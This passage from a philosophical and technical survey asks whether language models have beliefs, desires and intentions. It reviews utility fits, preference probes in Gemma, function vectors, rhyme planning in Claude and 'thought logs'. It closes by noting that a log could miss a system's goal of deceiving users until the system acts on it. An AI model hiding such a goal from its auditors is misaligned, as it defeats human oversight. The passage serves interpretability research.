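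The model trained on the inverse cube law may be a case of this. It used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when Slocum and colleagues prompted it to criticise a text that stated it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly reports that a model takes back a wrong answer only if it internally represents the answer as wrong while giving it. This representation often disagrees with the same model's answer to a direct factual question. Changing the internal state changed whether the model took its answer back, so the link is causal.

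Fragmentation seems to lessen as models improve. In *The MASK Benchmark*, larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions about the same fact, and the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study were the most coherent across tasks. But a test that stays within one context will miss fragmentation. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize measures that check only how confident a model is in a single answer for this reason.

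### An experiment to separate them

Acceptance depends on purpose and fragmentation depends on context, so an experiment could vary one while holding the other fixed. It would need models whose attitudes are known in advance, and the cake claim could supply three. Researchers would ask one model to assume 450°F for the sake of a game. They would train another on documents of every kind that give 450°F. They would train a third on recipes that give 450°F and oven manuals that give 350°F. Here is what each should then do:

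| Test | Assumes 450°F for a game | Believes 450°F throughout | Believes 450°F only in recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the game and ask for a recipe to use today | 350°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| Keep the game going and ask for an oven manual | 450°F | 450°F | 350°F |
| Show it both figures and ask which is right | 350°F | 450°F | Either, perhaps after noticing the conflict |
| Switch off the state behind its 450°F recipes, then ask for a manual | 350°F | No longer reliably 450°F | 350°F, as before |

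The first two rows are the most useful for telling the three models apart. If a claim disappears when its purpose ends, that suggests acceptance. If it disappears when only the kind of document changes, that suggests fragmentation. Researchers could then run the same tests on a claim that a chatbot learned in ordinary training and see which of the three models it most resembles.

The three models would also provide some of the labelled examples whose shortage makes probes for attitudes so hard to train. A probe trained on claims about cakes to distinguish playing the game from holding the belief could be tested on claims about gravity or golf. It would have to outperform the standard truth probe, which classified both prompted and trained claims as true.

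The first row is the weakest. Telling a model that the game is over works only if the model takes the message as sincere, and it might treat the message as part of the game. Researchers could reduce this risk by telling the model to assume 450°F in one conversation and asking for the recipe in a new one that contains nothing from the first. This works for an assumption made in a prompt, but if training has taught a model to go along with a claim, the purpose is in the weights and a new conversation will not remove it.

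## Attributing desires to a neural network

The tests of the cake claim assume that the model is trying to give a recipe that works. A model that wanted to ruin the cake could believe that 350°F is the right temperature and recommend 450°F. An interpreter who assumes the wrong desire will therefore infer the wrong belief, and vice versa.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together in 1984, and Goldstein and Levinstein use his definitions to explain why having one requires having the other. On his account, people desire something if they are inclined to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if that belief and their others were true. Someone who wants coffee and believes the café is open will walk there, even if it is shut.

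By this principle, even a thermostat seems to desire a room at 70 degrees, because it turns on the furnace, which would bring the room to that temperature if the thermostat's reading were right. Some philosophers find this too permissive and have added further conditions.

### A short list and a long one

Friedman and Duede take three conditions for desire from work by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on agents built from language models. A desire must have content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, it must have effects, and common-sense generalisations about desire must be largely true of it. The main such generalisation is Stalnaker's principle, so the conditions add little to that principle except the requirement that there be an internal state that has these effects.

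In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) borrow a longer list of features of desire from a survey by the philosopher Tim Schroeder. A state counts as a desire if it has enough of these features, though none is strictly necessary.

| Schroeder's feature | What a language model would need |
|---|---|
| Someone who desires a thing tends to do what they believe will bring it about | Actions that change when its information changes |
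| They tend to take pleasure in its seeming true, and displeasure in its seeming false | Feelings, or states that do the same job |
| They tend to believe it is good | A belief about value |
| They tend to attend to reasons for having it | Sensitivity to such reasons |
| Creatures tend to desire what is good | Mostly good aims |
| Creatures tend to desire what they need to survive and reproduce | Needs of this kind |
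| Creatures normally desire pleasure and are averse to pain | Feelings |
| Information about whether the thing is so tends to capture their attention | Extra weight on that information during processing |

A language model could in principle have the features of desire that concern action, belief, reasons, goodness and attention, and researchers could test for each. Survival and reproduction have no clear equivalent for a file of weights that anyone can copy. But living creatures usually want these things, and a system could lack them and still have other desires, so their absence is only weak evidence that it wants nothing.

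Pleasure is the more serious obstacle, and Cappelen and Dever give three replies to the objection that a system without it cannot desire anything. First, people sometimes want things without pleasure, like a runner who wants to finish another 50k race but takes no pleasure in having finished it. Second, pleasure may matter only because it motivates, in which case another motivating state could replace it. Third, if desire does require felt pleasure, they would conclude from the evidence of language models' desires that the models feel pleasure too.

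The first reply is enough, since no single feature on Schroeder's list is required. The last reply is much weaker, because it can be no stronger than the evidence that the models have desires, and the sceptic doubts that they do.

### Turning choices into numbers

Most experiments start with choices. Researchers offer a model two options many times, in both orders, and look for scores that would explain how often it picks each one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an option *x* as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², so that a model may choose differently on different occasions. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

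P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose a model can write a story, solve an equation or tidy a spreadsheet. Suppose also that each variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. The model picks the story over the equation 69% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, the story scores 0.5 more than the equation. It picks the equation over the spreadsheet 84% of the time, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the equation scores 1 more than the spreadsheet. If we set the spreadsheet's score to 0, the equation scores 1 and the story scores 1.5.

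Given these scores, the model should pick the story over the spreadsheet Φ(1.5), or 93%, of the time. If it does so only 40% of the time, no set of scores will fit all three results well. With thousands of comparisons, a program finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, and researchers check how well those scores predict choices left out of the fit.

As with rewards, the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. A model that was eager to do all three tasks could have the same scores as one that would rather do none of them. The scores show the model's order of preference among the options on offer, but not whether it wants any of them.

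### Coherent, but not very stable

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, and did so more accurately in larger models.

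Some of the findings concern action. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a certain museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. The models also tended to value a state according to what it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the stated probabilities unrealistic, which suggests the models were using what they knew about causes.

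The best-known results were exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*, so small differences in *b* can change the rate a lot. When *a* is 0.2, a difference of 0.46 in *b* gives a rate of ten to one, and changing that difference by 0.18 would multiply or divide the rate by about 2.5.

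Later work found shifts of about this size. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) write that the original preferences had persisted through translation, rewording and the addition of unrelated text, but that nobody had varied the task in which the choice arose. They had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but rankings within a category often changed, and the median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47.

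This makes it unwise to quote an exchange rate as a fact about a model. The models' desires may not have changed, though, because a writer drafting a Reddit post may choose what suits Reddit rather than what the writer prefers. The video script even required the model to speak as the user.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation of inconsistent choices, which is that a single model has several orderings instead of one noisy one. Suppose that a model uses each of these equally often:

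- story, equation, spreadsheet
- equation, spreadsheet, story
- spreadsheet, story, equation

Each ordering is consistent, yet the model will pick the story over the equation, the equation over the spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet over the story, each two times in three. Someone who fitted one score to each task would find the three scores equal and conclude that the model had no preferences.

### Preferences that do not motivate

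Stalnaker's principle requires more than consistent choices. If a model wants an outcome and believes that good work will bring it about, it should do good work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities that predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

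Promising a favoured outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. Judges who could not see which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models had room to improve, because when they were simply urged to do well, their work won 76.8% of its comparisons.

A defender of the fitted utilities could say that the models did not believe the sponsor's promise. Some evidence that they did is that their work got worse when the prize would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause. But a harmful phrase in a prompt might make a model cautious whether or not it believes the promise. A conscientious translator would also do equally good work for any charity while caring which one got the money. The result therefore shows that a high fitted utility is poor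 evidence that a model will work for something, but not that the models lack preferences about these outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a related study by Slama and colleagues, in which preferences predicted the models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task.

### A probe for liked tasks

Preferences about what to do next are closer to a model's behaviour than preferences about lives saved abroad. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a study from the MATS research programme, looked for an internal state behind preferences about tasks in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. This state, an "evaluative representation", would encode how much the model favours something and help to determine what it chooses.

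The experiment used 10,000 tasks, including real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gemma was given two tasks at a time and had to choose one to complete. Each task appeared in about 15 comparisons, mostly against tasks with similar scores. The utilities fitted to these choices were stable, correlating at 0.94 with those from three repeat runs. Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction, and avoided harmful requests.

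The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from Gemma's activations as it read that task alone, without being offered a choice. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.86. When used to predict which of two tasks Gemma would choose, the probe was right 77% of the time, compared with about 87% for the utilities themselves.

A probe could predict Gemma's choices by recognising the kind of task. If Gemma likes mathematics, a probe that detects mathematics will predict many of its choices without detecting the liking itself. The researchers therefore trained the probe on all topics but one and tested it on the one left out. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.82. A small text-encoding model, which represents the content of a task but not how Gemma evaluates it, reached 0.35.

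That comparison made the probe look better than it should have. After a reader objected that the encoder was tiny, the researchers tried a much larger one. It came close to the 0.63 reached with activations from Gemma before its training as an assistant. Much of what the probe detects may therefore be available from a good description of the task.

### Changing the preference and keeping the task

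Better evidence comes from changing what Gemma prefers while keeping the tasks the same. A probe that only detected cheese should give a cheese task the same score whether or not Gemma likes cheese. The researchers told Gemma in its instructions that it adored or hated one of eight subjects, such as cheese, cats or rainy weather. They then compared how much Gemma's rate of choosing each task changed with how much the probe's score changed. The two changes correlated at 0.95 on tasks about the chosen subject and at 0.65 across all tasks.

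The researchers also refitted the utilities under these instructions. The new utilities barely correlated with the old ones (0.11), but the original probe predicted the new ones at 0.63 from the activations that the new instructions produced.

In a harder version, the tasks mixed two subjects, such as a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told to love one and hate the other. The correlations on relevant tasks were 0.86 and 0.88 in two designs. The subtlest test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence, which gave the character an interest or a dislike. The task that matched the interest showed the largest rise of the 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons and the second largest in the other four.

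The assistant's probe gave mixed results on whole characters. It scored 0.74 at predicting the preferences of a practical Midwesterner and 0.73 for an aesthete who loathed mathematics, but only 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, whose favourite tasks were the harmful ones. A probe trained on the villain scored 0.68 on the sadist, so the two characters shared something that the assistant's probe did not detect.

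To test whether the probe's direction played a causal role, the researchers added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. This changed the probability of a choice by about 17 percentage points, whereas a random direction had almost no effect. The researchers called the causal evidence weak. They had selected pairs on which Gemma was already undecided, and in some of those its choice may have depended mainly on which task came first.

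### Stronger control in one model

In a later paper from the same project, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues used 6,000 tasks and an earlier layer of Gemma. They could raise the probability of the model choosing a given task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The direction has most of its effect in layers 17 to 26, but a probe reads it best at layer 32. The earlier study used a probe from layer 31, which is probably why the effect it found was modest.

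Gilg and colleagues also had Gemma process answers to harmful requests and to harmless versions of them. By default, the probe scored answers to the harmless versions higher by 4.52. When Gemma played a cruel character, the probe scored answers to the harmful requests higher by 1.15. A probe on a large text encoder's representation of the same conversations did not show this reversal, so the wording alone does not easily explain it.

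Several results limit what follows from this:

- In Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger model, a probe predicted utilities even better, but pushing along its direction hardly affected choices.
- When the researchers trained cruelty into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, the assistant's probe correlated with the new preferences at −0.10.
- Removing the direction from Gemma altogether left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged.

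The last of these is the most awkward because, by Harding's test for use, it suggests that Gemma was not relying on the direction. Other directions also predict Gemma's choices, so removing this one may not have removed the information. Even so, an intervention that can force a choice does not show that the model normally chooses that way.

The direction also separated true statements from false ones, with average scores 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the order reversed, perhaps because the assistant favours saying true things and the liar favours saying false ones. That would fit an evaluative representation. If so, a researcher who tested a probe only on honest assistants could easily mistake a preference for a belief.

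### Desire, prediction or habit

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the probe only detects kinds of task. They leave three explanations of what it detects.

It might read a *prediction* of what the current character would choose. A novelist can predict that a villain will pick the cruel option, and write it down, without wanting anyone to suffer. Training a network to continue text encourages such predictions, and the 0.63 correlation before assistant training suggests that Gemma had already learned some of what they require. Steering does not rule this out, because if Gemma writes whatever it predicts the character will choose, changing the prediction will change the choice.

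A test could have the assistant, speaking as itself, discuss which tasks the aesthete would pick. If the probe's scores followed the aesthete's tastes, the direction would encode a prediction about whoever was being discussed. If the scores still followed the assistant's tastes, the direction would be tied to the character that is acting, and so be closer to a desire. The test would not settle whether the desire belonged to the character or to the network.

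The direction might instead trigger a *habit*, since training rewarded Gemma for solving mathematics problems and declining harmful requests. A fixed habit is hard to defend as an explanation, because adding one sentence to a biography changed the scores without any further training. A more flexible habit of favouring whatever the instructions praise would explain many of the results, but not why steering with the direction made the cruel character choose helpful tasks.

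A desire differs from a habit in that its effect on a system's actions depends on what the system believes. Suppose researchers tell Gemma that a fault has swapped the two answers, so that answering "Task A" will bring up Task B and answering "Task B" will bring up Task A. A system that wants to do Task A and believes the warning should now answer "Task B", while one that has only a habit of naming the task it has learned to favour would still answer "Task A". Repeating the test with the probe's direction amplified would show whether the direction makes Gemma try to get a task or only name it.

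Until someone has such results, the safest description is that Gemma has an internal score for how much its current character favours a task, and that raising this score can change what Gemma does. No one has shown that this effect depends on Gemma's beliefs, so the score meets the short list's requirement for an effective internal state but not yet the requirement for behaviour that fits Stalnaker's principle.

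### Agents and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. If a small change in wording leads a model to behave quite differently, it is hard to interpret its behaviour as different ways of pursuing one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. The second reply is risky, because almost anything a chatbot does could count as an attempt to please someone. To support it, we would need a case in which pleasing the user requires the model to depart from its usual behaviour.

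In one study, GPT-3 made more generous offers for dividing a sum of money after it had played the recipient, while GPT-4's offers stayed the same. A more generous offer could reflect a new belief about what the other player will accept or a new concern for fairness, so the experiments with games do not settle what a model desires.

Agents that write software provide better evidence of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as breaking a large objective into parts, writing code across many files, running tests and trying something else when a plan fails. This is close to what Stalnaker's principle requires, since the agent adjusts its means to new information while pursuing the same end.

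Goldstein and Levinstein still think it is an open question whether the agents have desires, for three reasons. Users set the agents' goals, the agents keep no memory between sessions, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt and have no clear order of priority.

The first reason is weak, because an accountant who takes on a client's goal can really want to achieve it. The second applies less to agents that keep notes between sessions, and even a short-lived desire is a desire. The patchwork objection is better, and the work on changing contexts and unmotivating preferences supports it.

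The behavior of agents therefore supports attributing desires to them, but only for goals within a task. When an agent has failed twice to fix a program and tries a third approach, we can predict its actions better by assuming it aims to fix the program than by listing its habits. There is no comparable evidence yet that agents have a lasting desire that they bring to every task. To find one, researchers would have to give agents many unrelated tasks, leave some decisions in each to the agents, and see whether they use them to bring about the same outcome each time.

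## Attributing intentions to a neural network

Someone can want to eat a chocolate cake and also want to lose weight, but they can't act on both desires, so they eventually have to decide. Once they have decided to eat the cake, they intend to eat it. People can also intend to do things they don't want to do, such as exercise. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts a 1990 definition of intention as "choice with commitment", which fits both examples.

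An intention also differs from a prediction about oneself. Someone who expects to oversleep tomorrow doesn't usually intend to, and their prediction is wrong if they wake up on time. Someone who intends to wake up on time but oversleeps has failed to do something, but they needn't have been wrong about anything. This distinction is harder to apply to a language model because the model writes by predicting the next token, so a state that predicts a token may also cause the model to write it.

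### Five features of intention

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether language models have anything like intentions. He also goes through the argument in *Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He uses five features that philosophers associate with intentions, drawing largely on Michael Bratman's work. He doesn't treat these as a strict definition, and he allows that a state may have only some of them.

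Intentions have a *directive function*, which is to make the world match their content. They can concern *distant outcomes*, such as retiring in forty years, as well as immediate ones, such as clicking one's fingers. They can also have *abstract content*. For example, someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having decided which job, when, or how.

*Commitment* has two parts. An intention settles a choice between conflicting options, so someone who intends to meet a friend for lunch shouldn't also intend to be out of town that day. An intention is also fairly stable, because people don't usually reopen a decision without a reason. Finally, intentions have a *role in planning*. Someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to choose a place and buy tickets, and has a reason to turn down plans that clash with it.

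Desires, like intentions, can be directive, abstract and about the distant future. An intention therefore differs from a desire mainly in that it involves commitment and planning.

### Function vectors

Williams tested function vectors and the features behind planned rhymes against this list. Eric Todd and colleagues identified function vectors while studying how models pick up a task from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will probably continue with "dirty", even without an instruction to give opposites. A small set of attention heads carries information about the task from the examples to the answer, and the sum of their outputs is the function vector for that task.

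Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, explain how to find these heads. Researchers run the model on many prompts like the one above and average each head's activations. They then spoil the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is. Finally, they put one head's average into the spoiled run and measure the difference it makes:

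effect of the head = P("dirty" with the average put in) − P("dirty" without it)

They rank the heads by this effect and add together the outputs of the best few.

Researchers can add the resulting vector to the model's activations on a new prompt. If they add the vector for opposites while the model processes the single word "common", the model outputs "rare". Because of results like this, *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) suggested that function vectors may guide action in some of the ways intentions do.

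Opiełka and colleagues found that the content of a function vector is less abstract than one might expect from a model that can give the opposite of thousands of words. They tested seven tasks in four models, presenting each task as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they had almost no direction in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

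Opiełka and colleagues then gave Llama a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, ending in "salty →". Without intervention, Llama favoured the French word for "salty". Adding the vector for opposites from the English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from the French examples mostly favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from the multiple-choice questions mostly favoured an opening bracket.

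So a function vector seems to combine a task with a format for the answer. Some human intentions are that specific, but a person who intends to give an opposite doesn't start with a bracket just because the last test used brackets. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that respond to the task in any format. Vectors built from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points in all three formats, but they generally had weaker effects than function vectors taken from a matching format. The two kinds of vector came from largely different heads. In these models, then, one state best represents the task in general and another mainly drives the answer, whereas an intention would do both.

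*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then suppressed its features for opposites and added features for synonyms, found using an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the researchers had to amplify the added features to six times their usual strength. Claude therefore seems to represent the task and the language separately.

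### Tracing a rhyme

Williams's other candidate comes from the same study. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude might have improvised the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" in advance and written towards it. The finished couplet fits both explanations. Ward and colleagues (2024) give a formal definition of intention that researchers can use to infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour, but a single line of verse provides little evidence for such an inference.

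Lindsey and colleagues examined the model with a method called circuit tracing. They first trained a substitute for the model's neurons, with 30 million features that work much like the units in a sparse autoencoder. They then ran the prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final word. They removed the features that contributed little and grouped the rest by meaning to make a readable diagram. Since the diagram describes the substitute, they tested the diagram's predictions by changing the corresponding features in Claude.

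In the diagram, the path to "rabbit" led back to the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. They also promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like" earlier in the line.

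The interventions largely confirmed this. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that suited "habit". They also tried suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green", taken from a separate poem, at each position in the prompt. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. Across 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme.

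Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The substitute model may have failed to capture planning in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan.

### The same couplet in a newer model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. One model described an activation in words, and another turned the words back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break suggested that Opus was going to end the couplet with "rabbit", though it also mentioned "habit".

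The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations, subtracted the original's activations from the edited version's, and added the difference to Opus's activations at the line break. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and appeared about equally often.

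The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the description may not convert perfectly into an activation.

The edit changed the subject of the description as well as its rhymes. Opus may have written about a mouse because it now represented the poem as being about mice and cheese, without planning to end on that word. An edit that replaced "rabbit" with "habit" but kept the carrots would better distinguish these explanations.

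### Do smaller models plan?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a model plans only if it has a representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write text that leads up to it (backward planning). Finding the future word in the model's activations is not enough, because a probe could predict many future tokens even of a model that only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

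The simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, usually got this right, and it had features for "accountant" before it wrote "an". Switching off these features made it worse at choosing "an". Smaller Qwen models did worse at the task, but amplifying the same kind of feature in the 4B and 8B models greatly improved their answers.

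The models showed much less planning in couplets. Near the end of the second line, the larger Qwen models retrieved the rhyme from the end of the first line. Changing the rhyme features there often changed the final rhyme in the larger models, and it also changed the words before it. But those new words did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. A model steered towards the new rhyme produced it about as often after the original words as after the changed ones.

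Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Steering at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. For example, Google's Gemma2 9B originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also showed each model its own second lines without the first line or the final word. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance.

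A shared topic could explain part of that last result, since a line about a bird makes "sing" a likely ending even without a rhyme. Steering at the end of the first line is also ambiguous evidence of planning. If a model later uses information from that position to choose its rhyme, as Qwen does, then changing that information will change the rhyme whether or not the model had planned anything.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no plan at the line break in four smaller models. In one test, adding a feature for a word at the line break made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. In another, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that required a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin takes these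 results to limit where the earlier finding applies, not to refute it. This is reasonable because the models are far smaller than Claude, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that representations of a coming rhyme emerge at the line break in larger models.

### How the candidates score

Here is how the two candidates compare with Williams's five features:

| Feature | Function vectors | Features for planned rhymes |
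|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Adding one makes the model do the task | Adding one often changes the ending |
| Distant outcomes | At least ten tokens ahead | At least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstract content | A whole task, but often tied to a format | A word that many different lines could end with |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak, because rival words stay active |
| Role in planning | Little evidence either way | Good evidence in Claude, mixed in smaller models |

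Williams calls the result "mixed" in his summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. According to Friedman and Duede, he finds both commitment and planning doubtful in his paper. On the podcast, he called the case for planning fairly strong, with some caveats, and commitment the weakest point. The podcast judgement fits the couplets better, at least for Claude, where the planned word influenced the words before it.

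The case for a directive function is weaker than the table suggests. If a state's function is whatever it does, both candidates have a directive function. But on a teleological theory, the function depends on training, and in its initial training a model only predicts text that people wrote. Training may therefore have selected the "rabbit" features because they help to predict rhymes, and only incidentally because of this do they shape Claude's own verse. Later training on a model's own answers gives a better basis for a directive function, because the state then affects what the model writes, and the model is rewarded or penalised for what it writes.

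Even the effect on the word "like" doesn't show that the "rabbit" features are more than a prediction. Someone who expected another poet's line to end in "rabbit" would also think a comparison more likely earlier in the line. To distinguish a prediction from an intention, researchers could let the features become active and then write the next few words themselves, choosing ones that suit "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful". If the features only predict the ending, the prediction should change to "habit". If they are an intention to end on "rabbit", the model should still steer the line to that word, perhaps with "His hunger was a powerful thing for a rabbit".

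### Rival words and fallback plans

Williams doubts that Claude has committed to a word, mainly because "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break and both influence the line, whereas an intention is supposed to settle on one option and exclude the others. He also points out that models usually sample each token partly at random, so Claude might end the line with "rabbit" on seven runs out of ten and with something else on the rest.

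The randomness is the less important point. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude take the most likely token at every step when it wrote the carrot couplet, and the rival word was still active. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of commitment that moral responsibility requires, partly because probabilistic mappings from input to output fully describe how they work. But one could also describe a person's behaviour with probabilities, and that wouldn't show whether the person ever committed to anything.

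Friedman and Duede reply to Williams that people keep rival options open too. A sensible planner knows that plans can fail, and may carry one out in a way that leaves room for another. Someone who intends to eat at a Thai restaurant might pick one on a street with several other restaurants, in case it is full. The other restaurants influence which Thai restaurant the person picks, but the person still intends to eat Thai food.

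An active rival doesn't rule out commitment, but "habit" doesn't look much like a fallback plan. The diner goes elsewhere only if the Thai restaurant is full, whereas Claude could end on "habit" in another run without anything having gone wrong with "rabbit". A fallback should also remain usable after the first plan fails, but "habit" no longer makes much sense once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving".

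A simpler explanation is that Claude has not decided yet. At the line break it has not started the second line, and a person might also have two endings in mind at that point. The features would then represent options Claude is considering, and it would commit to one later, if at all, as the words it had written made that ending fit better. Researchers could test this by steering the model slightly towards "habit", by the same amount after each word. If the steering has less and less effect, the model is settling on an ending, although the words already written could explain some of the decline.

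### Decisions that take longer

A couplet is too short to test whether a decision is stable, but agents that reason before they act give researchers more to observe. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action agents favoured during their reasoning. The favoured action changed 6.0 times on average and typically settled around the middle of the reasoning.

The paper calls this point commitment, but identifies it in hindsight as the point after which the preference stopped changing. By that definition an agent never goes back on a commitment, so the result can't show that agents resist reconsidering. To test whether they do, researchers could give agents the same new reason to switch shortly before or shortly after they settle. They would also have to compare moments at which the agents favoured the action equally strongly, because an agent that favours an action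 more strongly is less likely to switch, whether or not it has committed.

The agents' writing also changed at this point. Across 1,004 decisions, 68% of the sentences before it were about reading the situation, compared with 29% afterwards. People make a similar shift when they stop asking whether to do something and start working out how. But an agent might equally be making up reasons for a choice it has already settled on. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it.

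## Recording a system's attitudes over time

An agent can change its favoured action several times as it reasons, so an interpreter who looks inside it only once could easily record a preference that the agent drops a few sentences later. The interpreter therefore needs a running record of what the agent believes and wants. Chalmers calls keeping such a record thought logging and treats it as the central challenge for propositional interpretability.

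### What a thought log contains

A thought logger is a separate system. It takes in the algorithmic facts about an AI system, perhaps along with facts about its environment, and produces a list of the AI system's attitudes as they change. Chalmers gives a very simple sample for a system playing chess, which has four entries:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system wins this game |
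| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | The system moves the queen to f8 |
| Action | The system moves the queen to f8 |

The first three entries each pair a whole proposition with an attitude, and the judgement also has a credence. The labels are coarse, since the second goal looks more like an intention, because the system has settled on a move and makes it, while the first could be a desire it has had since the opening.

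Chalmers points out that Lewis, in his paper about Karl, had already suggested a format for entries. Each entry gives the attitude (belief or desire), its degree, the time, and a sentence that expresses the content in a certain context. The entry for the chess system's judgement would be that, at move 30, the system believes to degree 0.8 what "Moving the queen to f8 will win" expresses in the context of this game. The context matters because the same sentence would be about a different position in another game. Lewis hoped to analyse all other attitudes in terms of belief and desire, but Chalmers would allow more kinds of attitude, and new notation for contents that no English sentence captures.

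A complete log may be impossible because a system may have infinitely many attitudes. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also has the dispositional belief that Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and any other claim could replace the one about pigs. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, recording only the most significant ones, or letting someone search for all the attitudes that meet a chosen criterion.

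Each of these methods leaves out something an auditor might want. A log of occurrent attitudes could go fifty pages without mentioning a user's nut allergy if nothing brings it up. A ranking by significance might put a goal of deceiving users near the bottom until the system acts on it. A search finds only the attitudes someone thought to look for.

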